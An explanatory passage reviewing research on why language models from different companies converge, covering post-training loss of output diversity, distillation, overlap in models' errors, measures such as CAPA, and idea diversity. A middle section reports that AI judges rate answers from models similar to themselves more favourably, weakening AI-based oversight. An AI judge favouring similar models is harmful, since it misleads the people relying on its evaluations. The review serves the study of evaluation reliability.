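Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. If those examples come from a few writers or models with similar habits, the model's answers become similar too.

The second is preference training, which relies on annotators' choices between two answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour answers to which the pretrained model already gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This bias towards the familiar is called typicality bias.

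A short derivation shows why this bias narrows the answers. Preference training usually seeks the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

old probability of y × exp(reward of y / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that several answers are equally good, but the raters' taste for the familiar adds α × log(old probability of y) to the reward. The new probability is then proportional to

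(old probability of y)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose the starting model gives three equally good answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α/β is 2. Cubing these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The first answer dominates, although it is no better than the others. Collecting more preference data doesn't solve the problem, because the bias is in the preferences themselves.

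The third step is reinforcement learning, often on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as calculations. It can narrow a model further by strengthening whichever successful method the model already uses most.

Narrowing each model's range of answers can make two models more alike if they started with the same favourite answer, or less alike if they started with different ones. If both start with the probabilities in the example, single runs of the two models give the same answer 38% of the time before preference training and 64% afterwards. If the second model instead starts with the reverse preferences (20%, 30% and 50%), matches fall from 29% to 11%.

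Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that pretrained models from three developers shared some favourite metaphors and differed on others. They asked Llama, OLMo and Qwen models to complete metaphors after a cheerful opening in the style of an AI assistant. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge. For time, Llama chose a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo and Qwen chose a thief in 85% and 76%. Since these models had not gone through post-training, their favourites must have come from pretraining.

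On balance, post-training seems to bring models closer together. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models from two open projects, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching stages. The average distance in meaning between different models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, though some differences in form grew. The research institute Ai2 made both projects' post-training recipes, so models from rival companies might converge less.

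### Where the variety disappears

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much variety a model's answers lost at each stage of post-training. It used versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights, for which Ai2 released both the data and the intermediate models. Each version produced 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, and another program measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much variety remained after each stage, with the pretrained model at 100%.

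| Version of OLMo 3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | 93% |

The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, was trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples from just two other AI models, and lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct version started from the Think model. Fine-tuning it on examples from more sources restored part of the variety, but preference training then removed it again. Both versions ended with about the same amount of variety. The versions that skipped the first two stages kept nearly all their variety but were much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think.

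Other researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Fortier and colleagues, however, found that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that both can be right, because the stage at which most variety was lost depended on the training data. Training also doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some combinations of model and data produced answers more varied than the examples the model was meant to match.

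It is also unclear how far post-training creates a model's favourites rather than reinforcing existing ones. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each subject. When that metaphor used the image the model already favoured, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers. The model did not adopt odd metaphors, such as time as a sandwich. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies habits but cannot introduce them, although in their follow-up test five to seven copies of an odd metaphor were enough to teach it. In a larger case, Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data (*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*). Post-training can therefore introduce a habit if the data repeats it often enough.

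A model's outputs can become more similar in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. In creative writing, the variety of the Think version's vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Wording can also become more similar. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared the first 25 words of answers to survey questions and found that the average word overlap between two answers from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights rose from 0.08 before post-training to 0.37 after it.

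For a panel, it matters whether the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted, so post-training had mostly removed wrong programs. About 60% remained on mathematics, where correct solutions had also become more alike, and 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions.

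The narrowing reduces what a user can gain from running one model repeatedly. On school mathematics, taking the majority answer of 16 runs raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, but the Think version's by only 0.4. Much of that difference arose because the Think version was already right 93% of the time on a single run. On a test built around common misconceptions, majority voting made every version less accurate, because the most common answer tended to be the misconception.

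Users can recover some of the variety by changing the request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a technique in which the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one from the list. Karouzos and colleagues tried stopping the Think version from writing out its reasoning, but its answers became no more varied and its accuracy fell on many tasks.

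### Shared text and distillation

Training can also lead models from different companies to make the same mistakes. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 questions. Fukui attributes this to the web text they were all trained on. This is plausible because most of the errors credited a script with a feature it lacks, which might happen if the models were repeating generalisations about better-known scripts. But Fukui did not examine the companies' training data. Also, 75 of the 172 questions asked whether a script had a religious use, which is a matter of degree, so some of the answers counted as wrong may reflect reasonable readings of the question.

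Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct route. Developers of open models commonly train them on answers from closed commercial models, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher model can recite its own training data, a student that learns from its outputs may be exposed to the same data. Two companies' models can then share training examples even though neither company gave the other a dataset.

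Learning from several teacher models should preserve more variety than learning from one or two. But the benefit may be smaller than developers expect, because models from different companies often give very similar answers to open-ended questions (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025).

Outsiders can only estimate how much distillation has taken place. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) looked for contradictions in what models state about their own identity and for answers that closely resemble another model's. Most of the well-known models it tested showed strong signs of distillation, but Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao did not. The test dates from January 2025, several model generations ago, and models can also give similar answers because they trained on the same web text. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) has since applied the idea to how AI agents use software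 tools.

### How much does shared lineage matter?

*Hidden Clones* (2026) found that, among 17 models that answer questions about images, the average error correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. This difference is moderate, and it would be much larger if common ancestry were the main cause of shared errors. By the formula for effective votes, two models from the same family are worth about 1.2 independent votes, and two from different families about 1.3.

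Among text models, the effect of sharing a family is sometimes too small to detect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. Errors were not clearly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families. The error correlation was 0.91 between two runs of the same model, but 0.59 between single runs of two different models, so a user could get less similar errors by changing the model, whether or not the family changed.

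Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were somewhat less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. But the share of cases where both models were wrong differed by less than one percentage point between mixed-family and same-family pairs, partly because the mixed pairs included more of the weaker models, whose extra mistakes offset the lower correlation.

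A more specific test of distillation also failed to find the expected effect. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied how 14 small language models internally separate true statements from false ones in different subject areas. The arrangement was similar across models, and Vicidomini had predicted in advance that shared distillation would explain this. But two models trained without distillation matched the common pattern better than both of the distilled families. This shows that models can become similar without distillation, but it is one researcher's study of internal structure in small models, so it does not rule out an effect of distillation on errors.

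Brand names are also an imprecise guide to lineage in these comparisons. Two models with different names may have learned from the same teacher model, which would make "different families" look more alike than families with separate histories. Models with the same name may come from separate pretraining runs, which Chang and colleagues' results suggest can matter a great deal.

### Do better models converge on the same picture of the world?

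Models might also become alike because they are all learning about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A representation is the list of numbers a model converts an input into, such as a sentence or a picture. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that models develop similar representations as they become more capable, despite differences in architecture, data and even the type of input.

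The best-known test uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the pictures with the closest representations in an image model. They do the same for the captions in a language model trained only on text, then count how many neighbours match. If a photograph of a dog on a beach and its caption have similar neighbours, the two models organise these scenes similarly. Huh and colleagues found that the match improved as language models became better. If the trend continued, models from different companies would become alike even if they shared no data.

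Later tests support a narrower version of the hypothesis. Some similarity scores rise with model size for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this and found that a measure of similarity in overall structure no longer rose with size, but larger models still agreed more on which inputs are close neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with the overall-structure measure.

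Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how researchers measure it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, the match largely disappeared in larger sets of pictures and captions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes this at least partly to comparing the same number of neighbours in every set. The nearest neighbours are closer in a larger set, so the models have to agree on much finer distinctions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that a single caption describes a scene incompletely, and that language models differ in how much the exact wording affects them. Correcting for this changed the ranking of the models and the apparent effect of size.

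Models that converge on the truth will agree more often because they are right more often, which does no harm to a panel. The danger is that their remaining mistakes will coincide. Similar representations do not prove that this happens, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

### From small models to frontier models

Nobody outside the companies that build frontier models, the strongest available, can repeat these experiments on them. The tests that separate the effects of random seed from those of data used models with at most a billion weights. The clearest evidence that different training methods produce different errors comes from image classifiers. Researchers have studied post-training in models with up to 70 billion weights, but only in open projects with published recipes.

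Results from small models don't show clearly whether the seed matters less as models grow. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models' runs become alike faster, which suggests the seed might matter less in a very large model. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between runs on the same data was 0.78 at 150 million weights, 0.77 at 300 million and 0.81 at a billion, which is too small and uneven a change to extrapolate to larger models. They also cite an earlier project in which a single pretraining run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips, so academic groups can rarely repeat larger runs.

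When GPT and Claude make different mistakes, outsiders cannot tell how far the cause is data, post-training or chance. The cause matters for predicting whether a model's strengths will last. If one family is better at finding a certain kind of fault because its developer has special training data, the next version may well keep that advantage, but it may not if the advantage came from one particular pretraining run.

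## How often models from different companies make the same mistakes

Outsiders can count how often two models make the same mistake, even though they may not be able to trace its cause. They give both models the same questions, mark the answers and check how much the mistakes overlap. It is harder to decide how much overlap to expect from two unrelated models. Researchers use several measures, and the same two models can look very similar on one and only slightly similar on another.

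### Four measures of overlap

Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions, only one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. On 6 of those 10, they choose the same wrong option.

| Measure | This pair | Unrelated models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76% | 65% | Whether the models agree because they are right or because they share errors |
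| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 33% | How often both are wrong |
| Error correlation | 0.38 | 0 | Whether the wrong answers are the same |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0 | Differences in difficulty between questions |

Raw agreement between models mostly reflects their accuracy. Two models that are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will both be right, and therefore agree, on about 90% of questions.

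Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong removes this effect. If three wrong options are equally likely, unrelated models that are both wrong pick the same one a third of the time. But this score doesn't depend on how often both models fail, so a pair that fails together on 1% of questions can get the same score as a pair that fails together on 30%. Error correlation depends on how often both fail, but not on which wrong options they choose. In the example, it would be 0.38 even if the models had never chosen the same wrong option.

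Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that takes both into account, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. They then average over all questions. The result is the probability that the models agree if each draws its answers according to its own probabilities. This avoids exaggerating near ties. A model that splits 51% to 49% between two options has a different favourite from one that splits 49% to 51%, but the two are almost identical. The other quantity is

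chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first part is the chance that both are right, and the rest is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. If the models in the example are certain of every answer, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. Observed agreement is 0.76, so CAPA is 0.107/0.347, or 0.31. It would be 0.42 if their wrong answers always matched and 0.13 if they never did.

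### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, using a hiring task of their own and two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had 349 models, and most of its questions had ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The rate was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

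On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Training on the same web text can hardly explain this much overlap, so the models may be closely related.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models affects their agreement on wrong answers, holding the others constant. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and the same base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. Many models on the leaderboard are adapted versions of others, so those with the same architecture were probably often adapted from the same pretrained model.

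On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, and accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises agreement by about 5 points. If this pattern holds generally, the most accurate models, which people would most want on a panel, are also the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

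In the hiring task, 20 models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand and defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. The correlation between the errors of models from different companies was about 0.65, and sharing a developer made no clear difference.

### Effects on judging and hiring

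Shared mistakes distort the results when one model marks another's answers. Suppose a judge that would get 80 of 100 questions right marks a weaker model that gets 60 right. Both are right on 57 questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 12. If the judge accepts answers that match its own and rejects the rest, it credits the weaker model with 69 correct answers instead of 60, because it accepts the 12 shared mistakes and rejects 3 correct answers.

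Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. The judges generally overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones. A ranking based on these scores would make models look closer in ability than they are.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview from any of them. When the firms used various language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, the figure would be 75%, since they would all interview the same people. Using different models therefore leaves out far fewer people than using one model, but far more than random ranking would. Some of the 20% who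 got no interviews may have been unsuited to the job.

When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. In the same setting, firms were most likely to hire the best applicants when they used the newest model from each AI company. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

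Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that relying on a single algorithm raises the risk of excluding the same people everywhere. But they accept that several different algorithms use information better than one, provided the single algorithm is no better than any of those it would replace.

### Similar judges and dissimilar teachers

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. On two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the more accurate groups had higher CAPA. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Differences in architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent it.

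Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give better marks to models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the correct answers. Similarity was measured separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84. Much of this reflected accuracy, but with accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions (51%, compared with 41%).

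Many leaderboards exclude the judge from the ranking so that it can't favour its own answers, but other models that make the same mistakes as the judge still have an advantage.

Dissimilar models can also learn more from each other. In weak-to-strong training, a small model that has learned a task labels examples, and a larger model learns from these labels, including the wrong ones. Goel and colleagues used this method with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' average of 79.2%.

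The larger student models gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisors (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy). Goel and colleagues suggest that a dissimilar supervisor passes on knowledge that the student lacks. To test this, they looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained by the supervisor answered 42% of these correctly, though some of that may be luck. They point out that they have shown only a correlation. A causal test would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

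### Forecasts of real events

Exam questions may exaggerate shared error because question writers make the wrong options tempting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined forecasts instead. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT and Claude, 0.75 for GPT and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

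The outcomes dated from 2019 to 2025, so the models may have learned some of them in training. Spiro treated a question as probably leaked if all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. Removing these 154 questions only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. But this filter misses any leak that reached only one or two of the models or left any of them less than 95% sure.

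Such high correlations also have a statistical cause. Suppose half of the events happen, and two models each choose between forecasts of 30% and 70% by a separate coin toss. The forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. The correlations in the hiring task may be inflated in a similar way, because every model's error there is measured against the same human rating.

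Spiro's correlations therefore don't prove that the models share misconceptions, but they do mean that averaging the forecasts improves accuracy only slightly. By the formula for effective votes, three forecasts with an error correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three models also overestimated how many of the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

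*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided the leakage problem by using 113 questions from a tournament that began after the models' training data ended. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4's were further away. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out of the best combination of five forecasts lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so the exact gains may not carry over to new questions. Still, some companies' models seem to be much closer substitutes for one another than others.

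### Hard questions, tempting options and wrong answer keys

The main objection to this research is that models may fail together only because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose two unrelated models never miss half of the questions on a test and each miss the other half 40% of the time. Each model's overall error rate is 20%, so independent errors would coincide on 4% of questions. But on the hard half both are wrong 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the time, which is 8% of the whole test. The error correlation is therefore

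(0.08 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25

Within each half, one model's failure doesn't help predict the other's. The whole correlation comes from mixing easy and hard questions. CAPA doesn't correct for this either. It is 0.15 in this example if each question has four options and the models choose their wrong answers at random.

Agreement when both models are wrong would stay at one third here, as it should, but tempting options can inflate it. If 80% of the mistakes on every question go to one wrong option and 10% go to each of the other two, unrelated models will choose the same wrong option 66% of the time when both are wrong (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), which is more than the average on Helm. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes much of the agreement on wrong answers to tempting wrong options.

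Models can also favor answer options in certain positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing GPT-4.1 and several Claude models with a baseline that kept each model's distribution of wrong answers. It concluded that the two companies' models share some confident errors, but the comparison covered only 46 questions, and at least one result was not statistically significant.

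Models sometimes appear to make the same mistake because the test question is flawed. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such close agreement on an option marked wrong was rare. Among the 160 questions that no model answered correctly, the models usually split over several options, though less evenly than chance would predict.

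The problem grows as models improve, because faulty questions then make up more of their recorded errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined the apparent mistakes of three leading models and found that the original error rates combined real mistakes with faults in the questions and in the grading. When an answer key is wrong, two good models will often give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models share more errors.

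### Adjusting for difficulty

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a way to remove the effect of difficulty. It gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty. It also gives each question a discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Then

probability of a right answer = F(discrimination × ability − difficulty)

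where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Researchers choose the values that best fit the models' results. They then subtract each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlate what is left over, called the residuals. In the example with easy and hard halves, the residual correlation would be zero.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) adjusted existing results from 395 models on 27,842 questions for question difficulty. The median CAPA between models was 0.498, and the median residual correlation was −0.018. Zinner concluded that most of the overlap was consistent with question difficulty. But CAPA and residual correlation are different measures, so the difference between the two medians does not show exactly how much overlap the adjustment removed. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the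 same questions to be compared.

Zinner then gave 1,500 new questions to ten models. After the adjustment, models from different families still showed a small dependence of 0.068 (uncertainty range 0.039 to 0.093). The groups of models that tended to fail together hardly matched the grouping by company.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined the approaches of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, and reached a similar result. Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues. On both Helm and Hugging Face, most of the apparent correlation disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences in difficulty between questions, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

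However, the adjustment can also remove the shared mistakes that researchers want to find, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same misconception from the web, all of them fail the questions that depend on it. The method then classifies those questions as very hard and predicts the failures, which leaves no residual to correlate, even though the questions might be easy for a person or for a model trained on other text.

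Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by first analysing only OpenAI's models, which did not seem to be correlated after the adjustment. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, because they could then see that some questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Likewise, the similarity among 40 classifiers that predicted people's incomes became visible only when the analysis included other kinds of programs.

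Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible adjustment can explain away any pattern of shared errors, so researchers must decide in advance which causes of agreement to regard as ordinary. On Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or varied too little to reveal what they shared. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups that matched developer and model family more closely than skill in particular subjects, which suggests that some of the similarity there is real.

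Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty and concluded that it was not a significant cause of their trend, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. That result does not rule out difficulty, because its effect may not show up when the hard questions are examined separately. In the example with two halves, difficulty produces all the overlap, yet CAPA is zero on the hard half alone.

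### Differences between pairs

Shared mistakes are a problem for someone who relies on two models to catch each other's errors, whatever causes the overlap. In the example, both models are wrong on 8% of questions instead of 4%, and the user is exposed to all of those errors. The cause matters when the user considers replacing one of the models. If the overlap comes from hard questions, another equally accurate model will probably fail on the same ones, but if it comes from shared training, a model trained differently may help.

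Difficulty raises the overlap between all models of similar accuracy, so it can't easily explain why some pairs overlap more than others. Models from the same family usually overlap more than models from different families, but the size of the difference varies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models available in 2026 and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mix of general tests, compared with 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions, found a larger difference, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Some of its judges probably differed only in their prompts, which would raise the figure within families.

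Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared mistakes than model family. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a compression program to measure how differently each pair of models structures its text. (Two texts take up less space when compressed together if their structure is similar.) They then counted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. To account for wrong options that many models choose, they estimated how many matches to expect by chance for each pair from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched.

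On all ten tests, pairs of models that differed more in how they arranged their text shared fewer wrong answers, even when accuracy and differences in meaning were held constant. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. By majority vote, panels of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels not chosen this way. Correct answers rose by less, from 71.6 to 72.4, because disagreement often left a panel with no majority instead of a wrong one.

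Models that normally fail on different questions can still fail together if they receive the same bad input. In one of Zinner's experiments, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. Experiments with shared false evidence gave weaker and less certain results.

Comparing models in pairs also can't show how often all available models fail on the same problem. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems, and wrong answer keys or marking errors may account for some of them. Where the failures are real, neither voting nor choosing the best model for each question can produce the right answer.

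## Whether different models have different ideas

Exam questions have one right answer, so researchers can count the mistakes, but much of the work people give to AI models has many acceptable answers. For example, two AI reviewers might each suggest a good further experiment. The second suggestion is useful only if it differs from the first, because then the author has two experiments to choose from.

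### How to tell whether two ideas are the same

Two answers can express the same idea in different words. "Time is a river that carries us all" and "Like a stream, time never flows back" have almost no words in common but make the same comparison, while "Time is a thief" makes a different one. A program that only compared words would treat all three as different. Kayser-Bril (2025) points out in *Are all LLMs the same?* that identical phrases can also mean different things in different contexts.

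Researchers therefore often measure similarity of meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Answers with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two answers depends on the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the answers are unrelated.

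Another method is to have a person or an AI model label the main idea of each answer, and then count the ideas. A plain count gives a rare idea as much weight as a common one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore calculated an effective number of ideas:

effective number of ideas = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

where p is an idea's share of the answers and the sum covers all the ideas. If three ideas are equally common, the effective number is 3. If their shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, it is only about 1.9, because most of the answers repeat one idea.

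### Many models, one favourite metaphor

The best-known evidence that models have the same ideas comes from *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from people's conversations with a chatbot, then chose 100 and had each model answer every one 50 times. The main results cover 25 models from many companies.

Individual models repeated themselves a great deal. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Different models' answers were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues also plotted all 25 models' metaphors about time and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and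 a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests, but part of the gap arises because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used answers from 43 of the original models to measure the similarity between two answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

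| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, same model | above 0.8 | 61% or more |

Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 can therefore contain quite different ideas. The least similar pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind* averaged 0.71, although the two figures come from somewhat different sets of models and requests. In the latest version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison with unrelated requests only as a reference for the scale. Some of the sameness remains, since pairs of answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

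Counting the metaphors avoids having to interpret a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 80.5% used a river. Of the answers from the 43 original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. So there was no real second cluster, and the answers were, if anything, more uniform than two clusters would suggest. Among the newer models' answers that offered just one metaphor, 85% used a river, and the effective number of ideas was 1.86. Two random answers from that group would both use a river about 72% of the time.

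Time was an extreme case. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 other topics, including friendship, travel and the internet, and most produced more varied answers. On average across all 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that Claude could classify.

Each model's answers also remained somewhat distinctive. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and found that the 50 most alike came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that those 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct kind of answer, and from about 22 if answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. The result of eight suggests that a model's answers still resemble one another more than they resemble other models' answers, but it doesn't show whether the resemblance is in the ideas or the style.

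The models may also use the river often because people like it, as it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither group of researchers compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small trial, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Comparisons with people

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) did make this comparison, using three standard tests of creativity. One asks for unusual uses of an object, such as a fork or a hammer. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each the next one that comes to mind. The last asks for ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison was between 102 people recruited online and seven models, each from a different company.

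Individually, the models did about as well as the people, scoring slightly higher for originality on two of the tests and slightly lower on the chain of words. Wenger and Kenett then measured how much the answers varied within each group, using 1 minus the cosine similarity between answers.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
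| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

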